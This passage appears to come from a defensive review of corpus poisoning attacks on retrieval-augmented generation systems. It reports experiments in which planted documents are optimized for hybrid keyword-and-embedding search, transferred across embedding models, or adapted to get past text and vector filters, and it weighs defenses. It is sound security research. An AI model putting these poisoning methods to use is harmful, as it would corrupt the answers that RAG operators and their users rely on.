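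Thornton tested 50 attacks on about 68,000 posts from a computer security forum. Each attack planted two documents and succeeded only if both reached the top five results. When retrieval used embeddings alone, 38% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded when keyword search contributed 30%, 50% or 70% of the score.

Thornton then optimized the documents for both kinds of search. Both new documents reached the top results in all 25 trials at every weighting, compared with 38% for the original attack on embeddings alone. The reported success rates are lower, at 20% to 44%, because they also require the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions. These rates don't show partial protection, since the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time on embeddings alone by the same standard.

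The comparison is imperfect because Thornton ran the new attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where planted text competes with fewer documents. Still, the results don't show that hybrid search resists an attacker who prepares for it. BM25's formula is public, so an attacker can prepare without discovering a secret.

Other tests also suggest that keyword search works best against attackers who don't plan for it. Kumar and colleagues' false passages had success rates of at most 1.1% against a system that used only BM25. But BM25 returned nearly all of Hu and colleagues' texts, which were designed to share words with the question. Hybrid search weakened Qian's attack but didn't stop it.

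### Protecting one system or many

A blind attacker who edits a public web page may reach many RAG systems at once. If they all use the same embedding model, text crafted for that model can work on all of them. An attacker can also reuse such text. The ten passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif planted in Open WebUI came from an earlier experiment with a different corpus and different questions.

Using different embedding models across systems limits this kind of reuse. If every system ran Contriever, Shao and colleagues' documents for that model would reach the top 50 for 69% of questions on average. If only one system in ten ran it, and the rest used models like the others tested, the average would fall to about 11%. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which repeated Zhong and colleagues' experiments, likewise found that the crafted passages transferred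 poorly to other models. For Qian's attack, which depends less on the model, the same calculation gives a smaller drop, from 85% to 67%.

These averages don't mean an individual system is safe from an attacker who studies it. In a small case study, Thornton planted documents in a collection of about 157,000 pages from a network security company. The system searched the collection with MiniLM. Documents prepared for another collection and an OpenAI embedding model failed in all three scenarios. When Thornton used MiniLM to optimize documents for this collection, they ranked first or second in all three.

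Thornton concludes that operators should consider non-standard embedding models. The case study is weak evidence for this because the collection changed along with the model and only three scenarios were tested. Thornton also attributes much of the failure to the company's distinctive vocabulary and formatting. An uncommon model isn't necessarily resistant to attack, so an operator who switches to one might avoid mass attacks but become more exposed to a targeted one.

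### What secrecy is still worth

Garra and colleagues advise against treating the model's identity as a secret. This advice is sound for any system that outsiders can query, and it also follows from Kerckhoffs's principle. They recommend defending against the attacks that knowing the model makes possible.

Hiding the model arguably still makes the work harder for blind attackers, who have to guess the model or prepare for several. This advantage is small if the operator uses a popular tool's default model, and it hardly matters if the attacker can predict a question and write text relevant to it.

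Keeping the model's name private has little downside, although it makes it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. The downsides of hiding sources or accepting worse search results are much larger. An operator could reasonably keep the name private while testing the system as if attackers knew it.

### Defenses that don't depend on secrecy

The most direct defense is to control who can add documents and to give less weight to sources that strangers can edit. *DenialRAG* (2026) notes that the five defenses it tests act during retrieval or answering, after the poisoned document is already in the corpus. Operators who need open sources can filter out nonsensical text or abnormally long vectors, but Ben-Tov and Sharif got past both filters by adapting their attack. Their fluent passages kept most of the original attack's success, while their passages with shorter vectors still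 reached the top 10 for 9.6% of questions. Other defenses limit how much one document can influence the answer. RobustRAG, as described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), answers from each passage separately and keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the answers. Kumar and colleagues regenerate the answer repeatedly, leaving out one passage each time, then drop the passage whose removal most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty. This reduced the measured success of their own attacks to zero on Natural Questions, but with five passages it takes six runs of the language model before the final answer.
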